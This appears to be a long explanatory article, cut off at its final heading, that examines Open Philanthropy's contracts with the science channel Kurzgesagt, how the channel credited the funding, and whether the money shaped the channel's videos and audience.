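# Open Philanthropy's Funding of Kurzgesagt and the Dispute over Its Influence

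## The channel, the funder and the three contracts

Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell is a German YouTube channel that explains science, technology, history and philosophy in short animated films. Philipp Dettmer founded it in Munich in 2013, soon after graduating from university there, and its first video, about evolution, came out that July. By June 2026 the English-language channel had over 25 million subscribers. The channel is run by a private design studio, which had a team of about seventy when the channel turned ten and also publishes in German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and several other languages. In *A little about us*, Kurzgesagt says its vision is to encourage "a science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview" and that it thinks a utopian future is possible. It might well sympathise with a funder interested in the far future even without a contract.

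Between December 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy, an American funder close to the effective altruism movement, made three contracts with Kurzgesagt worth €6,672,144 in all. Critics say money from billionaires has shaped what Kurzgesagt tells its viewers, while Kurzgesagt says no sponsor has any editorial influence. Much of the best-known criticism is about another donor, Bill Gates, whose foundation gave the channel $570,000 in 2015. The complaints about Gates mostly concern poverty and climate technology.

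### The funder and its ideas

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna is a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, and Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given more than $4 billion through the organisation. All the known contracts with Kurzgesagt predate the new name. The Kurzgesagt money is about 0.15% of the more than $5 billion that Coefficient Giving now reports having directed since 2014.

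Open Philanthropy's published entries on Kurzgesagt say that it "recommended" each contract. Coefficient Giving, as the organisation is now called, explains that it currently investigates a proposal and then formally recommends it to an outside funding partner. None of the three entries names the partner who paid. Good Ventures is by far the most likely, because Coefficient Giving says its dedicated work with other donors began in earnest in 2024, after the last of these contracts. The critics are therefore almost certainly right about where the money came from, whatever its effects.

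Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its followers compare causes before they compare charities. Open Philanthropy does this by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much difference more money could make. In an Associated Press interview carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Major-Gift Fundraising*, Tuna defended the approach, arguing that philanthropy would miss "some of the biggest opportunities to help others" if every major donor simply followed a personal passion. The method has led the organisation to malaria vaccines, factory farming, housing policy and the safety of artificial intelligence.

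Longtermism is a narrower idea with many supporters in the effective altruism movement. It holds that improving the far future, in which most people may live, is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity lasts for many thousands of years, the people still to be born will vastly outnumber everyone now alive, and an event that cut off that future would do far more harm than the immediate deaths alone. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruists need not accept this view, and many who give to malaria charities reject it. Effective altruism and longtermism appear together in the entries on Kurzgesagt, where "improving humanity's long-run future" is the longtermist aim.

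### The contracts one by one

The first contract was for €2,413,800 over two years. It paid for new videos on "topics relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future", according to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*. Kurzgesagt also intended to use the money to translate existing videos into languages other than English. Open Philanthropy did not say how much would go to new videos and how much to translation. Its entry on the next contract dates this one to December 2021.

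Claire Zabel, who investigated the proposal for Open Philanthropy, and staff at Kurzgesagt reviewed the text of that first entry before publication. This makes it better evidence than a funder's summary usually is, because the studio saw the stated purpose in writing and apparently let it stand. Either side would now find it hard to argue that the other had added the link to effective altruism on its own.

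A larger contract followed in March 2022, providing €2,658,344 (about $2,978,000) for short videos on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Its tie to the funder's interests was much looser. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* describes only "some of this content" as featuring effective altruism and the long-run future, without specifying how much, and gives no term for the contract. Together with the December agreement, the contract brought the sum committed in about four months to €5,072,144, roughly three quarters of the total.

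Open Philanthropy also backed other video makers. It recommended a two-year grant worth $2,320,000 for Should We Studio, which was to make introductory animations, and a $50,000 contract with Gaëtan Selle for videos in French about longtermism. Video was one way the organisation tried to spread these ideas, and Kurzgesagt already had an audience.

The most recent known contract was for €1,600,000, about $1,700,000, and its stated purpose was again videos on effective altruism and the long-run future. This time Open Philanthropy didn't mention translation or short clips. In its list of grants, Open Philanthropy titled the contract "Video Production (2023)" and placed it two rows from a grant whose title includes "May 2023". If the list is in date order, the contract dates from about the same time, but only the year is certain. The video that set off the public dispute, by accusing Kurzgesagt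 of having been bought off by billionaires, appeared in December 2022, so the funder and the studio continued to work together after the accusation.

| Date | Amount in euros | Amount in dollars | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 2,413,800 | 2,649,936 or 2,855,224 | Two years | Videos on effective altruism and the long-run future; translation of existing videos |
| March 2022 | 2,658,344 | about 2,978,000 | Not stated | Short videos, "some" of them on those themes |
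| 2023 (month uncertain) | 1,600,000 | about 1,700,000 | Not stated | Videos on those themes |
| Total | 6,672,144 | about 7.3 to 7.5 million | | |

The €6.67 million covered more than videos about effective altruism. By its wording, only the 2023 contract, worth a little under a quarter of the money, was entirely for videos on the funder's themes. The other two also covered translations of older videos and short clips on any subject. How much of the total paid for themed videos is unknown, and anyone who cites the full sum as evidence of influence should say so.

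Open Philanthropy has at different times published two dollar conversions of the same euro amount for the December 2021 contract on its site, $2,649,936 and $2,855,224, a difference of $205,288. The lower figure implies a rate of about $1.10 to the euro and the higher one about $1.18. Both entries include the words "at the time of conversion", but the figures can't both come from a single conversion. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change, and it isn't clear which figure is later. The euro amount is the same in both versions, so it is the better basis for calculations.

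Some online accounts also misstate the value of the contract for short videos as €2.97 million, which is the dollar amount with a euro sign. The contract was for €2,658,344, so the error overstates it by more than €300,000.

### What kind of payment this was

All three payments were made under contractor agreements, though many accounts call them grants. The mistake is easy to make because Open Philanthropy listed them in its grants database and named a "grant investigator" for the first. Under a contractor agreement, the payer buys agreed work, whereas a grant or gift supports the recipient's own activity. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,100,000 to Convergent Research, an organisation that helps to launch research groups, for "general support". Each Kurzgesagt contract was more specific and covered videos of some kind.

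The funder has never explained why it used contracts. The reason may simply be that Kurzgesagt is a private company that also takes commissions, and a contract is the ordinary way to pay such a firm. The funder does not usually publish its contracts, but it makes exceptions for some with "grant-like" purposes. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives research on a priority topic as an example. The Kurzgesagt contracts fit that description fairly well, since the funder was paying for work it wanted for what it saw as the public's benefit, not for its own use.

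The use of contracts is mixed evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence. A contract normally sets out what the contractor owes, which suggests that Kurzgesagt had promised Open Philanthropy something more definite than good science videos. But a contract is also where a studio would naturally put its independence in writing, and Kurzgesagt says it does so in every deal.

The categories Open Philanthropy assigned to the contracts give a better idea of what it hoped to get from them. It put the first two under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and the 2023 contract under the narrower "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as a danger that could do grave, perhaps permanent, damage to people across the world. The term is broader than existential risk, since a pandemic that wrecked the world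 economy would count even if humanity recovered. In its entry on the 2023 contract, Open Philanthropy described the capacity-building focus area as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

Other awards under the same heading that year went to Non-Trivial for a fellowship programme, to Impact Academy for its Future Academy, and to Effective Altruism Funds for regranting. Alongside these, a contract for YouTube videos looks like the part of a recruiting effort that reaches the most people, a few of whom might go on to study these risks or work on them. The grouping is strong evidence of the funder's motive but much weaker evidence about the videos' accuracy or effect, because a film can interest people in a subject without distorting the facts, and it may not produce the recruits its funder hoped for.

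These records do not establish the narrower charge that Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt specifically to warn people about AI. Open Philanthropy had a separate focus area called "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which it used in the same list for $5,300,000 to Redwood Research and $1,535,480 to Apollo Research, two organisations that work on AI safety. It filed none of the Kurzgesagt contracts there, and none of the three statements of purpose mentions AI. The subject does fall within the stated themes. Coefficient Giving names advanced AI and bioengineering as the main concerns of its work on catastrophic risks, so a video on dangerous AI would have been a natural use of the money.

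### What the entries leave out

The three entries are each a few sentences long and do not specify which videos the money paid for, how many Kurzgesagt had to make, or by when. Open Philanthropy also did not disclose whether its staff could propose subjects, comment on drafts or reject a finished film. Because the entries are so short, the omission of approval rights does not show whether Open Philanthropy had any.

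The entries don't show whether Open Philanthropy had editorial control, meaning the power to change or veto what a video says. They are some evidence that it influenced topic selection, meaning which subjects get made into videos, because it attached money to named themes. A funder can have that influence without any control over the script. But the entries don't establish that Kurzgesagt would otherwise have made different videos, since the studio may already have had the same subjects in mind. The stated purposes also don't require a video to reach a particular conclusion. A video arguing that longtermism is mistaken would still be on a topic relevant to improving humanity's long-run future, although it's hard to imagine that the funder was hoping for one.

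Kurzgesagt has received at least three contracts from Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether it has received anything since 2023, and the funder's current way of publishing grants makes this harder to find out. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote a short summary of most of its grants until mid-2025. Each of its funds now keeps its own database. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases cover the "vast majority" of grants, entries typically appear within a few months of an award, and the funder decides whether to include contracts. A commenter on Jacco's *Historical EA Funding Data 2025 Update*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that the funder's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, the category that included all three Kurzgesagt contracts.

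## What viewers were told about the money

Viewers were much more likely to learn about the money from a sponsor credit than from the funder's grants database. A sponsor credit is a notice in a video, its description or a project page that names the funder. Kurzgesagt credited Open Philanthropy on at least four long videos between June 2022 and February 2024. The credits vary in how clearly they describe the arrangement, and none gives an amount.

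### Videos that credit Open Philanthropy

The earliest known credit is in the description of Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human*, a video about humanity's far future released on 28 June 2022. It reads "This video was created in partnership with the Open Philanthropy Project", using an older form of the funder's name. The line is already in a copy of the description from when the video had 166,385 views. The video has since passed 12 million views, so the copy must date from very soon after release. Kurzgesagt therefore named the funder months before the public accusations of December 2022.

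At release, the video's description opened with a link to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers. Kurzgesagt recommended it to viewers who wanted to learn about longtermism and help future generations. The linked page's address named both the channel and the video, so 80,000 Hours had evidently prepared it for this audience. The description didn't mention that Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of 80,000 Hours. YouTube hides most of a description until the viewer expands it, so the link was easier to notice than the credit further down. Kurzgesagt later removed the link from the top but kept the credit.

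Kurzgesagt uses plainer wording on its website, where the project page for the video, *The Last Human on Earth*, describes it as "sponsored by Open Philanthropy" and explains that the two "share an interest in what the far future of humanity might look like". The word "sponsored" makes clear that Open Philanthropy paid, whereas a partnership could mean that the two organisations exchanged ideas or divided up the work. The explanation also confirms that the subject was the reason for the sponsorship, though it leaves open who suggested it.

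Three later videos have a different credit: "This video was made possible through a grant by Open Philanthropy." One, about the dangers of biotechnology, was out by 4 July 2023, when the blog post *Kurzgesagt* (2023), by disassociated, quoted its narration. According to Video Highlight's *The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear*, a machine-made summary with a copy of the description, the video also mentions the funder's support at the end, so viewers who never opened the description could still have learned of it.

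Kurzgesagt's *The (Second) Deadliest Virus*, about smallpox, followed in August 2023. Its description, in Video Highlight's entry of the same title, has the same credit. The last of the four is Kurzgesagt's *What Happens AFTER Nuclear War?* (2024). Its credit is a little less certain because the wording comes from a fragment on an aggregator page, *What Happens After Nuclear War?*.

| Video | Published | Wording of the credit | Further link for viewers |
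|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Human | 28 June 2022 | "in partnership with" | 80,000 Hours on longtermism |
| The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear | By 4 July 2023 | "a grant by" | 80,000 Hours guide to careers in biological risk |
| The (Second) Deadliest Virus | 8 August 2023 | "a grant by" | Smallpox video by the channel Rational Animations |
| What Happens AFTER Nuclear War? | 20 February 2024 | "a grant by" | Not known |

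Kurzgesagt released 21 videos in 2023, according to an episode list for that year, and at least two of them credited Open Philanthropy.

The word "grant" doesn't match the contractor agreements in the funder's records, but Kurzgesagt probably didn't choose it to mislead anyone. It used the same sentence to credit Gates Ventures, Bill Gates's private office, in *This Disease is Deadlier Than The Plague* (2024), a video about tuberculosis, so the sentence looks like standard wording for philanthropic money. Still, it makes the arrangement with Open Philanthropy sound looser than it was.

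### Similar subjects, other sponsors

Some videos on topics close to Open Philanthropy's interests credit a different sponsor. Kurzgesagt's *Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?* (2022) came out in mid-August, about seven weeks after "The Last Human". Its description, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2022) reposted under the same title, opened by advertising the book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism, and credited the video as "sponsored by the author, Will MacAskill". MacAskill is a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism and 80,000 Hours.

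A count of only Open Philanthropy's credits would miss this video, the one that promoted a book on longtermism to viewers. The credit doesn't make clear whether MacAskill paid personally or from a publicity budget, and it doesn't connect the payment with the three contracts.

Kurzgesagt's video *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, published on 6 August 2024, has the sponsor credit that matters most to the charge that Open Philanthropy paid for warnings about AI. The credited sponsor was Brilliant, a company that sells online courses, and the description offered viewers a free trial and a 20% discount. Kurzgesagt also advertised its own "Survival Kit for the Future" to anyone "scared of an AI takeover", so it had its own commercial reason to make the danger vivid.

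The credit is good evidence that Brilliant paid for a place in the AI video. It doesn't rule out that Open Philanthropy's money had earlier helped the studio develop the subject, but nothing in the description or the funder's entries suggests it did.

Overlap between a video's subject and Open Philanthropy's causes is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy funded the video. Farm animal welfare is one of its long-standing causes, and in February 2025 Kurzgesagt released *How Much Does It Cost To Eat Ethical Meat?* The video's description opens with an offer from Ground News, a service for comparing news coverage. Open Philanthropy's name does not appear in the opening lines, where the channel usually puts its credits.

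### The sponsors page

Kurzgesagt also has a page, *Let's create together!*, for organisations that might want to pay for a video. A company with a product can buy a "sponsored endcard", an advertisement at the end of a video. An organisation can instead become a "credited sponsor" by covering the production costs of a whole video. Kurzgesagt recommends its videos as a "powerful tool" for those who want to "raise awareness for a certain topic".

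Kurzgesagt's offer to sponsors is stronger evidence of influence over topic selection than anything in the funder's entries, because the channel itself advertises the possibility. But it doesn't show that a sponsor can buy any topic. Kurzgesagt says it likes to work with "like-minded people who share our interest in relevant topics", and on the same page it promises scientific sources and checks by experts. The offer doesn't mention letting sponsors approve a script. The first project shown on the page is "The Last Human", which Open Philanthropy sponsored, so Kurzgesagt now uses that video to attract new sponsors.

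Under the heading "Brands that partnered with us", the page lists eight organisations:

- the European Union
- the International Committee of the Red Cross
- UN Environment
- Open Philanthropy
- the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation
- the Templeton Foundation
- the National Academy of Science
- Erasmus University Rotterdam

The list gives no amounts or years and doesn't connect most names to particular videos. It also omits Brilliant, MacAskill and Gates Ventures.

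Above the list, Kurzgesagt discloses a "generous grant" from the Gates Foundation in 2025, again without an amount, for its general mission of making "free & independently produced videos". Viewers are less likely to hear about general support than about sponsorship of a particular video, because no single video is the obvious place to credit it.

Kurzgesagt also made a video about its history, finances and values for its tenth anniversary in 2023, and admitted in the description that the channel was "still a bit of a black box to people". Its home page directs readers to answers about how it works with sponsors.

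### What the disclosure rules require

YouTube requires creators to declare paid product placements, endorsements and sponsorships by ticking a box in a video's settings. YouTube then briefly shows viewers a notice that the video includes paid promotion. The notice doesn't name the sponsor, so viewers could learn more from Kurzgesagt's written credits than from the notice alone. YouTube treats a video as sponsored if a third party financed all or part of it, which would seem to cover all four Open Philanthropy videos, but the descriptions don't show whether Kurzgesagt ticked the box.

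German law matters too, because the studio is in Munich. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement between the German states on broadcasting and online media, requires online advertising to be clearly recognisable and separate from other content. Sponsored programmes, including online video that resembles television, must clearly identify the sponsor at the beginning or end. Sponsors may not influence a programme in a way that impairs the provider's editorial responsibility and independence.

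It isn't obvious that the sponsorship rules apply to these videos. The treaty defines sponsorship as a contribution meant to promote the sponsor's name, brand, image, activities or products, but Open Philanthropy seems to have wanted to promote ideas. If the rules do apply, a credit in the description alone might not be enough, and giving Open Philanthropy a veto over the script would probably have been unlawful.

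Germany's Act against Unfair Competition is narrower. It requires businesses to disclose the commercial purpose of a commercial practice when that purpose isn't already obvious. The act is plainly relevant to Brilliant's discount and MacAskill's book, but a poor fit for a philanthropic funder with nothing to sell.

None of these rules would have required Kurzgesagt to disclose the sum, the contract or the funder's role in choosing a subject. A channel can follow them all and still leave viewers unable to judge how much a sponsor influenced it.

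### Matching the contracts to the videos

The amounts are public only because Open Philanthropy made an exception to its usual practice of not publishing contractor agreements. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the first entry before it was published, so they knew the sum would be public. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the relationship secret. But since publication was voluntary, the lack of an entry for a later year doesn't prove there was no contract.

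A viewer still can't work out which contract paid for which video. The known credits name Open Philanthropy but no contract, and its contract entries don't name any videos. The dates allow some guesses. "The Last Human" almost certainly belongs to the December 2021 contract, because the only other contract then was for short clips. The biotechnology and smallpox videos appeared in the summer of 2023, when either the first contract or the 2023 one could have paid for them. "What Happens AFTER Nuclear War?" came out about two months after the first contract's two-year term should have ended, which suggests the 2023 contract paid for it, although Kurzgesagt may have delivered it late.

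All four videos are full-length. The largest contract, the one for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, therefore has no identified video at all.

The list of four videos seems incomplete, given the size of the contracts. The two contracts for longer videos came to €4,013,800, or about €1 million per listed video. If Kurzgesagt had spent that much on each of its 21 videos in 2023, it would have spent about €21 million, or some €300,000 for each of its roughly seventy staff, which is implausible. Translation may have taken a large share of the first contract, and Open Philanthropy probably paid for other videos, whether or not they credited it.

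### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

Sponsor credits cover only deals that led to a video. Viewers rarely hear about the offers a channel declined or the subjects a funder proposed. In September 2026, however, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, disclosed an offer of money for a video on the dangers of AI. Worrall (2026) used Hossenfelder's title, *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, as a headline. The title implies that the funder wanted a particular conclusion, which would go beyond the stated purposes of the Kurzgesagt contracts.

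The physics blogger 4 gravitons described the offer more mildly in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026), as one of the grants that some effective altruists give to YouTubers for educational content about AI risks. The post doesn't name the organisation that made the offer, so the case provides little evidence about Open Philanthropy's own dealings.

4 gravitons argued that such an offer would have been perfectly reasonable for a different YouTuber. Children's programmes on American public television credit the government departments, foundations and companies that fund them, all of which want children to know more about certain subjects. Viewers accept this because the programmes teach well-established material. Hossenfelder's audience wants her personal judgement on disputed ideas, which makes a funder's money more of a problem. The blogger added that the two kinds of channel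 are often hard to tell apart on YouTube.

Kurzgesagt's history of smallpox fits the comparison with children's television well, but "The Last Human" fits it much less well, because viewers have to rely on the channel's judgement about questions that nobody can yet settle. A clear credit matters more on a video like that, yet the description under it used the word "partnership", and "sponsored" appeared only on the website.

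## What the videos say and how audiences responded

"The Last Human" argues for caring about the far future mostly through arithmetic. Kurzgesagt estimates that 117 billion people have lived so far, about 7% of whom are alive now. It then assumes 125 million births a year and asks how long humanity could last. Mammal species survive for about a million years on average. If humans do the same without leaving Earth, some 100 trillion people are still to come, about 850 times as many as have ever lived. If people instead settle 100 billion stars for ten billion years, with 100 million births a year around each star, the number of future people is a one followed by 29 zeros.

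Kurzgesagt concludes that almost everyone who will ever live is yet to be born, provided humanity doesn't destroy itself in the next few centuries or millennia, so what people do now matters enormously. The claim about numbers doesn't depend on space travel. In the comments under Lizka's *Kurzgesagt - The Last Human (Longtermist video)* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Lorenzo calculated that at 140 million births a year, half of all humans would have been born after today once 800 more years had passed, and 90% after about 7,000 years.

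The video tells viewers to take its numbers with "a gigantic grain of salt", but it treats the ethics less carefully. It calls the unborn "the most disenfranchised" group and says that quadrillions of them are at our mercy, as if people who may never exist were already waiting. Some philosophers doubt that failing to create someone can wrong that person. On their view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills, and the huge totals add much less to the argument. The video never mentions this objection. A longtermist funder would probably have been happy with the omission, but a studio that already shared the funder's outlook could easily have left the objection out unprompted.

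Kurzgesagt ends the video by announcing channels in six more languages with Open Philanthropy's support. The narrator says the funder's "values align with ours in many fundamental ways" and that the two will work together on more projects. Even viewers who never opened the description therefore heard Open Philanthropy named as the backer of the translations, but the narrator doesn't mention any payment for the video itself.

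### Collapse, and the missing subject of AI

"Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" came out on 16 August 2022, the same day as *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, who sponsored the video. Kurzgesagt points out that the Roman, Akkadian and Byzantine empires all fell without derailing civilisation as a whole. Engineered viruses and nuclear war make the modern danger greater, but the video presents recovery as likely. Its most practical advice is to stop burning coal, which survivors would need to rebuild industry.

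Some effective altruists were disappointed with both videos. "The Last Human" mentions asteroids, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, but not AI, which a commenter under Lizka's post called "the elephant in the room". The second video mentions AI only in the closing promotion for MacAskill's book. A forum member also complained that the video focused on catastrophes from which humanity would recover, when longtermists worry most about those that would permanently end its prospects.

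These complaints are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy bought "The Last Human" as a warning about AI, since a funder with that aim and control of the script would surely have included the subject. But the commenter who complained that AI was missing also suggested that mentioning it might have spoiled the optimistic mood that viewers liked, and a funder could have left it out for the same reason. The omission is also weak evidence about how the topic was chosen, because the video is about humanity's long-run future, as the contract intended.

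### The AI video and its sources

Two years later, Kurzgesagt made a whole video about AI, "A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?" It begins with animal brains, which use so much energy that most species evolved only the narrow intelligence they needed. Humans developed a general intelligence that could work on almost any problem and gave them control of the planet. Kurzgesagt compares early AI to a flatworm and a chess program to a bee. The next step might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do any mental task a human can.

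Whoever owned an AGI could run a million copies of it at once. The copies could do AI research and build AI that is even better at it. Some experts fear that this loop could quickly produce a superintelligence, a process they call an intelligence explosion. The video says a superintelligence might bring humans unimaginable wealth and happiness, or it might end civilisation. The video gives no odds for either outcome and does not mention effective altruism or the claims of future generations.

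The credited sponsor was the course company Brilliant, but Open Philanthropy wasn't as distant from the video as that credit suggests. In its published list of sources, Kurzgesagt thanks three experts for their feedback:

- Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a research fellow at Harvard
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time
- Robert Miles, a doctoral student at Nottingham who also makes videos about AI safety

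Kurzgesagt notes beside Kokotajlo's name that Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI. This tie is indirect because the money went to an employer rather than to the reviewer himself. Kurzgesagt discloses no tie for the other two reviewers.

In the same document, Kurzgesagt states that Open Philanthropy "is a sponsor of kurzgesagt" but "had no influence on the content and messages of this video". The document cites an article from March 2024, so Kurzgesagt was evidently still calling Open Philanthropy a current sponsor that spring or later. Kurzgesagt has an interest in denying influence, and nobody outside the two organisations can check the denial.

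Kurzgesagt also marks individual sources from organisations that Open Philanthropy supports. The marked sources include an OpenAI analysis that links more computing power to better AI, and a Machine Intelligence Research Institute page on the intelligence explosion. Two of the four sources for the passages on self-improving AI carry the mark. Open Philanthropy could therefore have influenced the video without speaking to Kurzgesagt, by funding research that the studio used. This kind of influence is hard to avoid in a small field with one very large funder, and Kurzgesagt deserves credit for pointing it out source by source.

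The document contains more dissent than the video. It cites Ragnar Fjelland's argument that AGI is impossible in principle, while the narrator says only that most AI researchers expect it this century. Kurzgesagt based that claim partly on a survey of 289 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

Kurzgesagt also toned the script down before release. The earlier script in the source document includes the line "The scary thing is this could happen suddenly", which is not in the finished video. In that script, some researchers fear that self-improvement "may be inevitable". The released narration drops "inevitable" and adds "This is all speculative." These changes run counter to any pressure on Kurzgesagt to make the danger sound more certain.

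### Before and after the first contract

If the money changed what Kurzgesagt covers, its subjects should look different after December 2021. TheTVDB's *All Seasons*, a dated list of the channel's videos, allows a rough comparison of the three years before that date with the three years after. The table includes full-length videos whose titles and descriptions suggest they are mainly about a threat to civilisation, humanity's far future or digital minds. It leaves out videos about climate change, ordinary diseases and hypothetical astronomical events, such as the Moon crashing into Earth.

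| January 2019 to November 2021 | January 2022 to December 2024 |
|---|---|
| What If We Detonated All Nuclear Bombs at Once? (31 March 2019) | The Last Human (28 June 2022) |
| What If We Nuke a City? (13 October 2019) | Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse? (16 August 2022) |
| How to Move the Sun (22 December 2019) | What Happens if a Supervolcano Blows Up? (18 October 2022) |
| Could Solar Storms Destroy Civilization? (7 June 2020) | How To Terraform Mars (11 December 2022) |
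| Can You Upload Your Mind & Live Forever? (10 December 2020) | The Most Dangerous Weapon Is Not Nuclear (2 July 2023) |
| TRUE Limits Of Humanity (11 May 2021) | How A Nuclear War Will Start (22 August 2023) |
| How To Terraform Venus (6 July 2021) | What Happens AFTER Nuclear War? (20 February 2024) |
| | A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention? (6 August 2024) |
| | The Most Insane Weapon You Never Heard About (5 November 2024) |

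That makes seven of 56 videos before the contract and nine of 62 after it, or about 13% and 15%. The difference is too small to mean much, and classifying a few borderline videos differently could reverse it. Without the three videos on the list that credit Open Philanthropy, the later share would be about 10%, so there is no sign that the funder's interests spread through the rest of the channel.

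The kind of danger changed more. Before the contract, two of the seven videos were mainly about human-made dangers, both nuclear. Afterwards, five of the nine were, and they covered engineered viruses and AI as well as nuclear weapons. The later mix is closer to Open Philanthropy's own priorities. "The Last Human" also differs from the earlier videos because it makes a moral case for protecting future generations, while they mostly explore what is physically possible.

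World events could also explain the shift. Covid-19 made people think about dangerous viruses, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived fears of nuclear war, and ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience that November. Kurzgesagt discusses ChatGPT at length in the AI video, which came out 32 months after the first contract. Any large science channel might have covered these subjects in those years.

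It is also unclear which videos were made during the funded period. Kurzgesagt said in 2020 that a video took about 1,200 hours to make, so it may have started some of the 2022 releases before the contract. Open Philanthropy did not say how long its 2023 contract would last, so it is impossible to say which later videos fell outside that period.

Kurzgesagt was also interested in these themes before the years the table covers. In the description of its second video on the Fermi paradox, from June 2015, the channel asks whether an ancient superintelligence wiped out the aliens. TheTVDB has no entries for 2016 to 2018, when the channel released "Do Robots Deserve Rights?" and a video on the "Great Filter", the idea that something stops civilisations from spreading through space. Including those years would probably make the change after 2021 look smaller.

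The funder's themes appear even less in Kurzgesagt's short clips, although no particular clip can be tied to Open Philanthropy's contract for short clips. TheTVDB lists 17 shorts from 2023, on subjects such as lasers, tardigrades and how to cut a sandwich. Only "The Next Atomic Bomb Is Made of DNA" is plainly about one of the funder's main concerns.

### Videos with and without the credit

Nuclear war is the best subject for comparing sponsors because Kurzgesagt has covered it with several. The channel clearly didn't need Open Philanthropy's money to make frightening videos about nuclear weapons. It worked with the International Red Cross on "What If We Nuke a City?" in 2019, and Open Philanthropy funded "What Happens AFTER Nuclear War?" in 2024. Nine months later, Kurzgesagt released a video about a Cold War plan for a bomb that could destroy everything. According to Lifeboat's copy of the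 description, the sponsor was KiwiCo, which sells science kits for children.

The credits suggest that sponsorship affected the links and promotions around a video more than its subject. Open Philanthropy sponsored both videos known to have sent viewers to 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill sponsored the one that advertised his book. The AI video promoted science courses and Kurzgesagt's own merchandise.

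Comparing funded videos with the others gives only weak evidence about whether sponsors influenced the scripts. Sponsors choose projects that already suit them, so funded videos would differ from the others even if no sponsor made a request. Money for one video can also free staff to work on another that credits a different sponsor. Only four Open Philanthropy videos are known, one of them a history of smallpox, so a single exception would change the result.

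### How viewers reacted

The first comments on "The Last Human" delighted many effective altruists. One reader of Lizka's post, who was used to outsiders sneering at the movement, found the YouTube comments "incredibly inspiring". Another warned that they looked less positive when sorted by newest instead of most popular. Neither reader compared the numbers of positive and negative comments, and YouTube ranks comments higher when other viewers like them.

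A third reader, Anton Rodenhauser, suggested that effective altruists should take jobs at Kurzgesagt and "steer them to create even more EA-aligned content". Critics could fairly quote this as evidence that some people in the movement wanted to influence the channel from inside. But this was one forum user's idea, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy or Kurzgesagt took it up. The suggestion would also have had little point if the movement already controlled the scripts.

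The collapse video did worse with the public. It had 1.2 million views on its first day, and its top comments were mostly critical. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum collected the objections. Viewers thought that:

- the video never answered the question in its title
- ancient empires were a poor guide to modern society
- the script was Eurocentric and left out the Bronze Age collapse
- worrying about hypothetical future people distracted from suffering now
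- the whole thing looked like a sponsored promotion for MacAskill's book

The last complaint came four months before the public accusations of December 2022. These viewers had noticed the sponsor because Kurzgesagt named MacAskill and advertised the book. This disclosure let them discount the message, and at least some did.

The video may not have been very good promotion. Another forum member watched it with friends who had never heard of longtermism. The friends came away thinking that civilisations had collapsed before, that ours would probably recover and that people should stop burning coal, which they already believed. They were still confused about what longtermism was and how it related to effective altruism. An essay by MacAskill in *The New York Times* explained it to them better. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small group, but it is one of the few accounts of what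 newcomers took from either video.

### What the clicks measure

The only figures on what viewers did after watching come from the 80,000 Hours link under "The Last Human". Six days after release, a commenter called Bella shared the organisation's figures under Lizka's post. The video then had 4.2 million views, and 3,134 people had clicked through to the article on longtermism, or about 0.07% of views. Of those, 85 subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter, or roughly one for every 49,000 views.

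Bella gave the sign-up rate as 2.24%, against a site average of 4.2%. But 85 sign-ups from 3,134 visitors is 2.7%. The lower rate would fit about 3,800 visits, so it may include repeat visits by the same people, though Bella didn't explain it. Either way, visitors from Kurzgesagt were less likely to subscribe than the site's usual visitors. The figures also leave out most of the audience, since the video now has more than 12 million views.

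The video had a tiny direct yield as a recruitment tool in its first week. A funder looking for a few recruits might still have been satisfied, but newsletter sign-ups don't measure whether anyone changed career.

Clicks on the links in the video's description can't show whether it changed anyone's beliefs. A viewer could accept the whole argument without opening the description, and someone who clicked might have already agreed or wanted to find fault. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show the video to a random half of a group and then compare both halves' views on future generations, preferably again some months later. Even a large effect would be evidence only of Kurzgesagt's influence on its audience, not of Open Philanthropy's influence on Kurzgesagt.

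## The accusations and the channel's reply

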